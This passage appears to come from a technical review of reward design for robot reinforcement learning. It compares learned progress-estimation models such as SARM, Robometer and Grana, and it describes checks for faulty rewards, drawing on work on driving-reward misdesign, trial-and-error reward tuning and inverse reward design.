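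STDR outperformed two rewards based on image similarity on all 14 simulated tasks, and matched or beat handwritten rewards on several difficult ones. The table gives percentage success rates on three ManiSkill tasks, using the best version of each policy.

| Training method | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 95.9 | 94.3 | 63.2 |
| Handwritten dense reward | 95.5 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
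| Sparse reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Imitating the same demonstrations | 12.0 | 12.9 | 6.0 |

STDR did as well as the handwritten reward when the robot only had to pull or push, but was 33 points behind when it had to grasp. That fits Yang and colleagues' observation that a grasp is hard to see because the gripper takes up little of the image. The handwritten reward instead uses exact measurements from the simulator.

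The physical-arm test used STDR only to score videos. After training on ten successful videos per task, STDR gave steadily rising rewards to five new successes and low rewards to failures such as a dropped object. No policy was trained on the arm, so the test does not show whether one would find a way to exploit the reward.

### What people still have to do

DrS and DEMO3 need someone to choose the stages and write a test for each. Mu and colleagues found that ChatGPT suggested stages close to their own, but on a real robot the tests also need touch sensors or trained detectors. STDR replaces the stage tests with videos but still needs a test for final success. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains policies for real robots, still defines a completion criterion for every stage of its long task and uses a separate reward model for each.

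*GORDON* (2026) tries to find the stages automatically. It learns a reward from demonstrations that show how objects move but not the robot's actions, and the reward rises in steps that match the stages. A single reward for the whole task was enough for short tasks but generally not for long ones, which needed a separate reward and policy for each stage GORDON found.

Rewards are harder to learn for tasks whose stages can happen in different orders. STDR learns one sequence from its videos and adapts poorly to these tasks, such as when a robot may put either the cup or the plate away first. Nine of the 18 test tasks in *RoboLongR* (2026) have a flexible order, and its method keeps correcting the reward while the robot practises. The method shares one reward model across tasks but needs 20 demonstrations with marked stages for each new task, which would be 1,000 demonstrations for 50 task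 categories.

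## Estimating progress from video across many tasks

A designer with 50 task categories would like to train one reward model for all of them. A general progress model takes a video and a written instruction and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the task is complete. It needs no object positions from a simulator, so it can score a physical robot. It also avoids the new stage tests that DrS needs for each task and the new expert videos that STDR needs.

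The vision-language judges used in reward search rate the behaviour of a trained policy. Estimating progress is harder because the progress model must score individual moments of an attempt, including moments when the robot drops something or does the steps in the wrong order.

### Why elapsed time is a poor label

Training a progress model requires videos with a progress value for each frame. The easiest value to assign to frame t of a video with T frames is t/T, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Nobody has to watch the video to assign these values, and they are often good enough for a short task such as picking up a cup.

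Elapsed time works badly as a measure of progress when stages vary in length. Suppose one person flattens a crumpled T-shirt in 20 seconds, then takes 80 seconds to fold it and put it away. The flat shirt gets a label of 0.2. Another person takes 160 seconds to flatten the shirt and 40 seconds for the rest, so the flat shirt gets 0.8. *SARM* gives the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, for identical states in T-shirt folding. A network trained on both labels will tend to predict a value in between.

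Labels based on elapsed time are even less reliable for failed attempts, because they keep rising while a robot looks for a dropped screw. They therefore make sense only for successful demonstrations, but a robot in training fails often, and its reward has to reflect those failures.

### One stage estimator for each task

For SARM, people mark where each stage begins and ends in the demonstrations. A program then works out the average share of the time that each stage takes, and uses these shares to set the labels. At a point τ of the way through stage k, the label is

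y = P + ατ,

where α is the average share of stage k and P is the total share of the stages before it. If picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening 40%, folding 40% and putting away 10%, a flat shirt always gets 0.5. A shirt halfway through folding gets 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

SARM uses two networks. One estimates the stage from camera images and joint positions, and the other estimates progress within that stage. Because the researchers left out demonstrations with serious mistakes, they also trained on rewound video, in which the task appears to be undone.

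Training on rewound video made SARM clearly better at judging a physical robot's attempts at folding. It correctly sorted 35 of 36 attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. A version trained without rewound video got 30 right because it scored attempts that went wrong too highly. Yet that version had a slightly lower error on human demonstrations, so a test on successful videos alone would have favoured the worse reward model.

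The main experiments used SARM's output to weight actions in recorded demonstrations that the policy imitated, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. Actions followed by progress got more weight. Starting from a flat shirt, the policy succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 1 of 12 when all actions had the same weight. From a crumpled shirt, it succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with none. With weights from ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from elapsed time and rewound video, it succeeded in 6 trials from a flat shirt and 3 from a crumpled one. The advantage over equal weights is large, but with 12 trials from each starting state, the advantage over ReWiND could be due to chance.

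Weighted imitation is also an easier test of a progress model than reinforcement learning is. The policy copies actions that people have taken, so it has little chance to find situations that the model scores too highly.

### General models for many robots

SARM needs new stage labels and a new stage estimator for every task. General models start from a pretrained vision-language model and learn from many tasks at once. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

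Robometer still uses elapsed time as its label for expert demonstrations, but it learns from failures in another way. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video shows the task done better. A program creates these pairs without asking anyone to compare them:

- a successful attempt and a failed one at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
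- a normal video and a partly or wholly rewound version of it

Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The model can learn from a failed attempt without a progress label, as long as there is a better attempt to compare it with. These comparisons seem to help a good deal. Robometer scored 0.66 with them and 0.29 with progress labels alone on a test of ranking failed, flawed and successful attempts, where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct order.

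Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, chose a coarser output, a score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode. In three simulated tasks, policies learned faster from these scores than from a network's success-or-failure labels. A continuous score worked no better, and people find it harder to assign consistently. When Lee and colleagues compared versions of the reward model from different points in its training, the more accurate versions produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance.

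To get enough failures, they reused videos of successes. A video of a robot putting a cup on a plate becomes an example of failure if they change the instruction to "put the cup in the sink", and an example of partial progress if they cut the video short. They then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked. No model did well on every kind of task, but the two they had trained came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones.

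These tasks were mostly short, and Lee and colleagues left longer ones to future work. Five levels would be too few for a task with nine stages, because each level would cover nearly two stages and the robot could finish a stage without its score changing.

### A shared set of actions

To avoid labelling SARM's stages again for each task, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 21 general actions, such as pulling and pouring, and one extra class for everything else. The 21 actions covered more than 90% of 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. One network identifies the current action from about six seconds of video, and its output determines which parts of a second network estimate progress.

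The target for the second network is the share of the time that remains, with a minus sign:

−(T − t)/T = t/T − 1.

This label is again elapsed time, minus one. The two flat shirts would get different labels, −0.8 and −0.2, so recognising the action does not remove the inconsistency that SARM's labels were meant to fix. Knowing the action also gives little information about how far the task has got. A robot that clears six plates from a table picks up a plate six times, and the second network has to infer from the images how many are left.

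On ten tasks, SARM2 had an average squared error of 0.020. The 80% reduction claimed in the abstract over the strongest alternatives is about right for general models that had not trained on these tasks, such as Robometer, which had an error of 0.093. The reduction is 44% compared with ReWiND, which was trained on the same ten tasks and had an error of 0.036.

Chen and colleagues then used SARM2 as a reward for reinforcement learning on a physical robot. Every policy started from the same version and learned from the robot's own attempts over three rounds. The table shows how many trials succeeded.

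| Reward for the robot's attempts | Fold shorts from flat | Fold crumpled shorts | Clean a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Success only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Robometer, adapted to the tasks | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the sparse reward made the policy worse at folding crumpled shorts because success at the end of three minutes does not show which movements helped. Their explanation is reasonable, but the fall from four successes to two could easily be chance. The whiteboard result is stronger evidence for SARM2. People had to label about 100 of the robot's attempts before SARM2 could score the rest. The set of actions comes from two-armed robots working at a table, so a robot that moves around would need a new set.

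### Adding up finished stages

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions. A person gives the model, also called Grana, a list such as "place the wing", "insert the screw" and "tighten the screw". The model chooses the stage the robot still has to finish and estimates how much of it is done. Because the descriptions are part of the input, the network can handle a new list without a change to its structure.

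If k stages are finished, the current one has progress p, and the list has K stages, total progress is

P = (k + p)/K.

Suppose a robot is assembling a model airplane in nine stages. It has finished six and is halfway through the seventh, inserting a screw, so its progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, p, its progress within the stage, falls to 0. Total progress falls only to 6/9, or 0.67, because the robot keeps the credit for finished work, such as attaching the wing. PRM4RL, in which a language model wrote the progress function, added up stages in much the same way, but it read them from the simulator's state, while Grana has to recognise them in video.

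Choosing the wrong stage distorts the score. If Grana chose stage eight while the screw was half inserted, and still judged the stage half complete, the score would be 7.5/9 instead of 6.5/9. To limit this error, Cao and colleagues also train the model on its own wrong choices, teaching it to answer 0 if the chosen stage is later than the true one and 1 if it is earlier. Choosing stage eight then gives 7/9 and choosing stage six gives 6/9, both close to the true score, but choosing stage nine would still give 8/9.

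The formula also assumes that finished stages stay finished. Suppose the robot knocks off a wing that it attached in stage two, leaving five of the nine stages complete. If Grana keeps choosing the screw stage, the formula gives at least 6/9, which is too high. If Grana goes back to the wing stage, the formula gives about 1/9, which is far too low.

A person also decides the order of the stages. Suppose the list for setting a table is "cup, plate" and the robot puts down the plate first. The cup is still the unfinished stage, so progress stays at 0 until the cup is in place, then jumps to 1. The designer can supply a second list in the reverse order, but has to know which order the robot is following.

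### Labels for flawed and failed action

Grana's training videos include mistakes, so Cao and colleagues needed progress labels that could fall as well as rise. Annotators mark where each stage starts and ends and whether it succeeded. They also label periods when something went wrong as "suboptimal" if the action is poor but loses no progress, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle, or "regressed" if it loses progress, such as dropping the screw. Unmarked periods count as normal.

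A program turns these marks into numbers. Within one attempt at a stage, a second of normal action adds 20 times as much progress as a second of suboptimal action. If a successful attempt consists of five seconds of each, the normal action accounts for about 95% of the progress. Regressed action sets the progress in that stage to 0, where it stays until the robot starts to recover.

In one recording, the robot handles the screw normally for 8.3 seconds and then drops it. For this stage, the program lets an attempt that ends in a drop reach at most 0.95, and assumes that it takes at least nine seconds to get there. Progress just before the drop is therefore

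0.95 × 8.33/9 ≈ 0.88.

Total progress falls from 6.88/9 to 6/9. It stays there for the next 19 seconds while the robot picks up a drill, takes it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. Progress then rises to 7/9 over about ten seconds as the robot picks up the screw and inserts it. If the labels were based on elapsed time, the stage would have been labelled 73% complete before the robot picked the screw up again.

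Twelve annotators tried this method on 100 recordings. It took them 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes when they gave progress scores directly. Labelling 15 five-minute recordings of a new task with this method would therefore take a little under two hours. Reviewers accepted 90% of the labels without changes, compared with 76% of the direct scores.

Cao and colleagues also trained a different model, Robometer, with the labels. It then ranked good moments above poor ones in the same stage of the airplane task 84% of the time, up from 64% with its original labels.

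### How accurate the estimates are

Cao and colleagues trained Grana on 200 tasks, most of them short, and tested it on 50 others without any further labels. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best alternative, Robometer, had an error of 0.227. If true progress were spread evenly over the scale, answering 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.289. An error of 0.18 would still be more than one and a half stages in a nine-stage task.

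For long tasks, the researchers therefore adapted each model with 15 labelled recordings of the task. They also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without adaptation. It received the list of stages and answered the same two questions as Grana. The table gives the error in stages, so an error of 1 means the estimate was typically off by one stage.

| Task | Stages (up to) | GPT-6 | SARM | SARM2 | Robometer | Grana |
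|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric circuit | 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Toy fire engine | 9 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Model airplane | 9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red model car | 10 | 0.52 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo model car | 18 | 1.81 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Grana had the lowest error on every task. GPT-6 came second on three of the five without any labelled recordings, but it was off by nearly two stages on the longest task.

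Dividing the question into stages accounts for part of these results. GPT-6's error on the red-car task was 1.58 stages when it estimated progress through the whole task directly, but 0.52 when it first chose the unfinished stage and then estimated progress within it. The same change reduced the error of Grana's underlying model on the airplane by 17%, after training on the same 15 recordings.

Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be choosing the stage. Without any labelled recordings of the red car, Grana chose the right stage 69% of the time and had an error of 1.38. GPT-6 chose correctly 87% of the time. When Grana used GPT-6's choices but made its own estimates within each stage, its error fell to 0.49, slightly lower than GPT-6's own error. Adapting Grana with 15 recordings raised its stage accuracy to 95% and reduced its error to 0.39.

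Using GPT-6 as the judge throughout training would be slow and expensive. One estimate takes about 42 seconds, so scoring a typical 340-second recording once per second would take nearly four hours if the queries ran one after another. It would also cost about $38, or $38,000 for a thousand attempts. Grana takes 0.16 seconds per estimate on a high-end graphics processor, so it can score the same recording in under a minute.

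### Whether better estimates train better policies

For reinforcement learning, Cao and colleagues reward the change in estimated progress from one step to the next, so a robot that waits gets no reward, however much of the task it has finished. This resembles potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor in front of the new value, so making progress and later losing it could yield a small net discounted reward. The policies in these experiments learned only from recordings, so they could not try this during training.

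Grana had no labelled examples of the two tasks in this test. The policy trained with Grana inserted a star-shaped piece in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 for the best alternative reward. The policy moved a tube from a box to a rack, a task with three stages, in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 5 of 12. Each lead is only three trials, so these results are encouraging but weak evidence.

For the airplane and red car tasks, the researchers used weighted imitation, as in SARM. The robot first learned from 20 demonstrations and 12 recordings made with human corrections. In the next round, 12 new recordings of the robot succeeding on its own replaced the corrected ones.

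| Round and task | Equal weights | Weights from SARM2 | Weights from Grana |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, airplane | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| First round, car | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Next round, airplane | 6 of 12 | – | 9 of 12 |
| Next round, car | 5 of 12 | – | 8 of 12 |

No single row is convincing, but together the rows total 31 successes in 48 trials with Grana's weights and 21 in 48 with equal weights. The gain in the second round is interesting because all the new recordings were successes, so a sparse reward could not have distinguished the useful actions in them from the useless ones.

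For these experiments, however, Grana had adapted to each task using 100 labelled recordings, five times the number of demonstrations the policy had. A designer who had those recordings would want to first try a policy that simply imitates the successful ones, but the comparison does not include such a policy.

The largest effect came from using Grana while the robot worked, without retraining the policy. In a tractor-assembly task, a smaller version of Grana tracked progress from the camera images. When progress stalled or the robot seemed to skip a stage, a second model generated short videos predicting the results of four possible movements, and the robot carried out the movement with the highest predicted progress. The robot completed 9 of 10 assemblies with this method and 2 of 10 without it.

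### When the scene looks finished but the task is not

A closed drawer looks the same whether or not there is anything in it. If a robot is supposed to open a drawer, put an object inside and close it, a progress model that judges the final image may give a high score for closing an empty drawer. In the coffee-delivery task, the robot's position also didn't show which steps it had already done, so a reward machine tracked them from a list of events. *RoboLongR* tries to learn to track them from video instead.

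The reward model has a memory that carries information from earlier images to later ones. To teach the model that order matters, a program swaps two neighbouring segments of a successful demonstration, for example so that the drawer closes before the object goes in. The correct progress label is 0 from the first out-of-place segment onward. The remaining labels are based on the square of the fraction of time elapsed, (t/T)².

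In a test with 180 pairs of videos, one in the right order and one rearranged, RoboLongR gave the correctly ordered video a higher average score 90% of the time. ReWiND managed 55%, little better than guessing. In reinforcement learning on 18 simulated tasks, policies succeeded 31.8% of the time with RoboLongR's reward, 22.6% with ReWiND's and 6.8% with a sparse reward. Leaving out the rearranged videos lowered the success rate with RoboLongR's reward to 24.3%. On a physical arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10 of 40.

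The method can also penalise correct behaviour. If a robot may put away the cup and the plate in either order, swapping the two steps creates a valid video that is labelled 0. This may be why RoboLongR beat ReWiND by 14 points on tasks with a strict order but by only 4 points on tasks with a flexible order, though the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways.

RoboLongR gives the estimated progress as a reward at every step, and success ends the episode without a bonus. This brings back the problem of the brick-stacking robot that would not let go. With γ = 0.99, a robot that reaches a score of 0.9 and waits for the remaining 400 steps collects about 88, while one that finishes on the next step collects at most 1.

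Part of the answer is to correct the reward during training. The program flags any failed attempt whose score ever rose above 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, it updates the reward model to give all three lower scores. Without this correction, the average success rate was 28.4%. But a failed attempt does not show where the reward went wrong, so the update lowers the score for every moment, including when the robot correctly opened the drawer. *RoboLongR* acknowledges this limitation, and that the correction does not remove the incentive to wait.

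### Using progress only at the start

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VLLR, a method that uses progress estimates only briefly to limit the harm from wrong ones. VLLR trains a robot to find and fetch objects in simulated houses. A language model divides each instruction into stages, so nobody has to write them by hand. However, the model needs a structured description of the rooms and objects, which a robot in an unfamiliar house would not have.

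A vision-language model then estimates progress from the camera images, and the robot receives a reward whenever the estimate reaches a new high. A single estimate that is too high can therefore block later rewards. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, perhaps because the model mistook another object for the target, the robot gets no further reward until an estimate exceeds 0.9. To prevent this, after each batch of attempts a program compares every estimate with the median of its neighbours and discards any that are far above it.

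These rewards train only the value function, and only for the first 200,000 of 20 or 50 million steps. After that, the robot learns from a reward for success and a small reward for confidence, which is higher when the policy strongly prefers a few actions. The progress estimates are therefore only a first guess, like a potential, and later experience can correct them. Stopping early also saves money, since using the vision-language model for all 50 million steps would take 250 times as many queries.

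The table shows what each part added to the success rate, in per cent.

| Training | Fetch an object | Find an object | Find an object by its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 65.2 | 85.0 | 79.7 |
| With progress at the start | 68.0 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| With the confidence reward | 69.2 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| With both | 70.7 | 87.6 | 90.1 |

Either addition alone gave most of the benefit. With the confidence reward already in use, the progress estimates added only 0.4 to 1.5 points. They did more for speed in the fetching task. There, a score that also counts wasted steps rose from 54.7 with the success reward alone to 60.4 with the confidence reward and 63.8 with progress at the start. But a confidence reward is risky because a policy can be confident and wrong. When Yong and colleagues gave it too much weight, training became unstable and the policy's performance collapsed.

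## Checking a reward before relying on it

A few lines of arithmetic show whether holding a brick pays better than stacking it. Finding the same fault by experiment takes a full training run, so it makes sense to start with the checks that need no training:

1. Collect about a dozen varied attempts at the task, rank them from best to worst, and compare the ranking with the returns that the reward gives them.
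2. Calculate the return for simple behaviour that nobody wants, such as doing nothing, stopping before the last stage or repeating one stage.
3. Train a policy with the reward, then train another with a different algorithm.
4. Repeat the test in changed conditions, such as new layouts or starting positions.
5. Watch what the policies do, especially when the score and the behaviour seem to disagree.

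The procedure is the same for handwritten and learned rewards. For a learned reward, the designer runs the network on recordings it did not train on, including recordings of failed attempts.

### Comparing returns with preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the first check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of attempts. For each pair, a program then checks whether the reward gives the higher return to the attempt that the person prefers. The coefficient is

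σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs whose order by return matches the person's ranking, and Q is the number whose order is reversed. X is the number of pairs tied only in their returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for the opposite order.

In one example, a self-driving car has four options. One option has a 90% chance of a safe trip, with a return of 10, and a 10% chance of a crash, with a return of −50, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

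| Option | Return | Order by return | Order a person would probably choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The two orders agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

This reward ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above one that stays parked, even though its score may sound acceptable. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so this mistake lowers it no more than swapping two drives that are almost equally good. A designer should therefore check which pairs the reward ranks wrongly, as well as the score.

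Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the attempts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The proof assumes that the task never ends, so with short recordings the potential left over at the end could still change the order of the attempts.

The attempts also have to be varied. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained with different rewards. In a small grid task, they found that scores from 12 attempts correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. For a task with stages, the set should include attempts that fail at each stage and some that do the stages in the wrong order.

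In their user study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the grid task. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's performance measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners chose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them saw the returns for pairs of attempts that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained with those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant but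 fragile, because the standard error for the group of five was also 20 points, as it would be if one reward always worked and the other four never did.

Tuning was slow even with the coefficient, taking 44 adjustments on average compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, policies trained with these models scored 1,011 on the benchmark's own reward, compared with 2,540 for policies trained directly on that reward. A designer who trains a reward to agree with a set of preferences can't test it on those same preferences, so they need to keep some back for testing.

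EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), instead measures the distance between two reward functions. It too ignores potential-based shaping, and it requires no trained policy. But as Muslimani and colleagues point out, it needs a correct reward to compare against. So it can help check whether a learned reward could replace a working handwritten one, but not whether the first reward for a new task is right. A small distance also doesn't guarantee good training, as the BIRD experiments showed.

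### Rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail. A car has to make progress, avoid collisions, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable, all at the same time.

Returns could be estimated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, for example, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for wrecking the car, which is equivalent to losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip therefore gives a return of about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

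The other two rewards put the parked car first. But a real car has to choose between staying parked and a trip that might end in a crash. To find how much risk a reward tolerates, Knox and colleagues calculated the chance of success, p, at which the two choices have the same average return:

G_parked = p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash.

One of the two rewards was for crossing a junction. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a crash and 1 for reaching the other side, with five steps per second. A four-second crossing therefore returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and waiting for the full 20 seconds returns −1. This gives

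p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835.

Under this reward, without discounting, driving has a higher expected return than waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in training, the threshold is about one in eight.

A designer can also work out the penalty from an acceptable crash rate. If the penalty for a crash is C, the highest crash rate acceptable under this reward is 1.8/(C + 0.9). Lowering that limit to one crash in 10,000 crossings would take a penalty of about 18,000 instead of 10. With a penalty that large, an agent that crashes often early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a smaller penalty that is raised to its full value as the policy improves.

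Even the most cautious of the nine rewards tolerated about one crash per kilometre, a far higher rate than that of drunk teenage drivers. One of the nine was for a racing game, which the paper says should not have to meet real-world standards.

These tests are two of eight sanity checks in the paper. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

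| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to do the task, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 examined in detail discussed such a guarantee |
| Wrong preferences | A higher return for an attempt that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
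| Wrong risk tolerance | Accepting more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track when it should not have |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward ignores, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms for one outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
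| Trial and error | Changing the reward until the agent learns well | All 8 whose designers described the process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor or when episodes end | 9 of 10 |

In any task with stages, a reward for progress can give the same average to an agent that never finishes and one that sometimes does. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. Similarly, a robot that always assembles half a model airplane earns as much on average as one that completes the airplane half the time. Adding a reward of 1 for completion raises the average to 1 for the taxi or robot that finishes half the time and leaves the other at 0.5.

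### Changing the algorithm and the conditions

Most designers outside driving research also use trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. To see how well it works, the researchers gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm.

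The task was a 200-step version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid. The agent scores for every step it is not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants set the reward using four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were.

Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards failed to express the task. In at least one layout, the policy that maximized the reward did not get the highest possible score. Many of these rewards would have passed a test in a single layout, because 25 of the 30 worked when the food and water were close together but only 14 worked when they were as far apart as possible.

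One participant set rewards of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. It could instead walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty (about ten steps on average) and walk back. Allowing for the chance of getting thirsty on the way, this earns roughly 0.67 per step if the food is three steps away. In the larger layout, where the food is nine steps away, it earns roughly 0.41, so the agent does better by never eating.

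Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The brick-stacking robot kept hold of its brick because its rewards added up in this way. A designer testing a robot arm could look for similar faults by moving the objects further apart, adding an obstacle or changing the time limit.

Participants also fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues found that, of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one of the three, the agent stayed fed for about 28 steps per training episode using one participant's discarded reward, but only about 0.2 steps using the final one. The test for overfitting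 was fairly loose, though, since a difference of four steps per episode with any one algorithm was enough.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained four algorithms with each of 107 rewards. One reward kept the agent fed for an average of 46 steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. Picking the most extreme case exaggerates the difference, but it remained large in 30 further runs, where the averages were about 28 and 3. Across all the rewards, the rankings from different algorithms correlated at between −0.08 and 0.25, so a reward's rank with one algorithm was a poor guide to its rank with another. Even with a single algorithm, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a nearly unrelated ranking of 5,196 rewards.

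All of this evidence comes from one small grid world, and the exact figures probably won't carry over to robots. A reward that fails with a second algorithm may still be fine for training one robot, but it is a poor basis for comparing algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, a fixed one that states the task and one the designer can tune to help a particular algorithm learn.

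### Watching the behaviour

Even a good score can be wrong, as scores often were on BIRD's humanoid tasks, so checking a reward also means watching recordings. The most useful ones show failures with high returns, which some progress models produce, or successes with low returns.

Bad behaviour may come from a faulty reward or from an algorithm that failed to find anything better. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the recorded attempt just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. Suppose a robot earns 10 for putting a plate on a shelf and loses 0.05 per step. It knocks over a cup and finishes in 50 steps, for a return of 7.5. Going round the cup would take 60 steps and return 7. The reward therefore favours knocking the cup over and needs a penalty for it. If going round the cup had returned more, the designer should have looked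 for the problem in the training.

### Treating the reward as evidence

No designer can test every situation a robot might meet. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and take into account where the designer expected to use that reward.

Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true reward R would write reward W is proportional to

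exp(β × average true reward),

where the average is over the behaviour that W produces in training, as measured by R. A higher β means that the robot assumes a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around to estimate which true rewards are likely, given the one the designer wrote.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't think to include it in the reward. On a new map with lava in the way, a robot that follows the reward as written drives straight through the lava.

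Suppose the true reward for a square of lava could be −10, 0 or 10. All three would have led to the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer any of them. A robot using inverse reward design stays uncertain, and if it also plans cautiously, it goes round the lava in case the true value is −10.

In another example, two sensors that always agreed in training give different readings for some squares, with one indicating grass and the other the target. The literal robot heads for those squares, while the cautious one goes to a target that both sensors detect.

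Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach did substantially better than following the written reward literally, including in tests where the designer had not given the robot a lava detector. The tests used small grids with four types of terrain. One drawback is that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar but harmless carpet.

Many of the rewards that participants wrote in the hunger experiment worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones, which is the kind of mistake this method assumes designers make. A designer can use the idea without the mathematics by recording where a reward was tested and having the robot stop or ask for help anywhere else.

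### What no check can settle

Every check compares the reward with what somebody wants, but sometimes nobody has decided what that is. Knox and colleagues ask how much a passenger gains from a taxi that stops short of the chemist's. The answer depends on whether the passenger needs urgent medicine or a snack, and on how far they can walk. A designer who has never thought about such cases can still rank them, but the ranking may change the next day. A high coefficient of agreement between the reward and that ranking would then show only that the reward matches a guess.

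People may also disagree about what crash rate is acceptable, as a passenger in a hurry and a cyclist in the next lane would. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This gives outcomes a common unit, but someone still has to decide whose costs to count and what dollar value to assign to a frightening ride.

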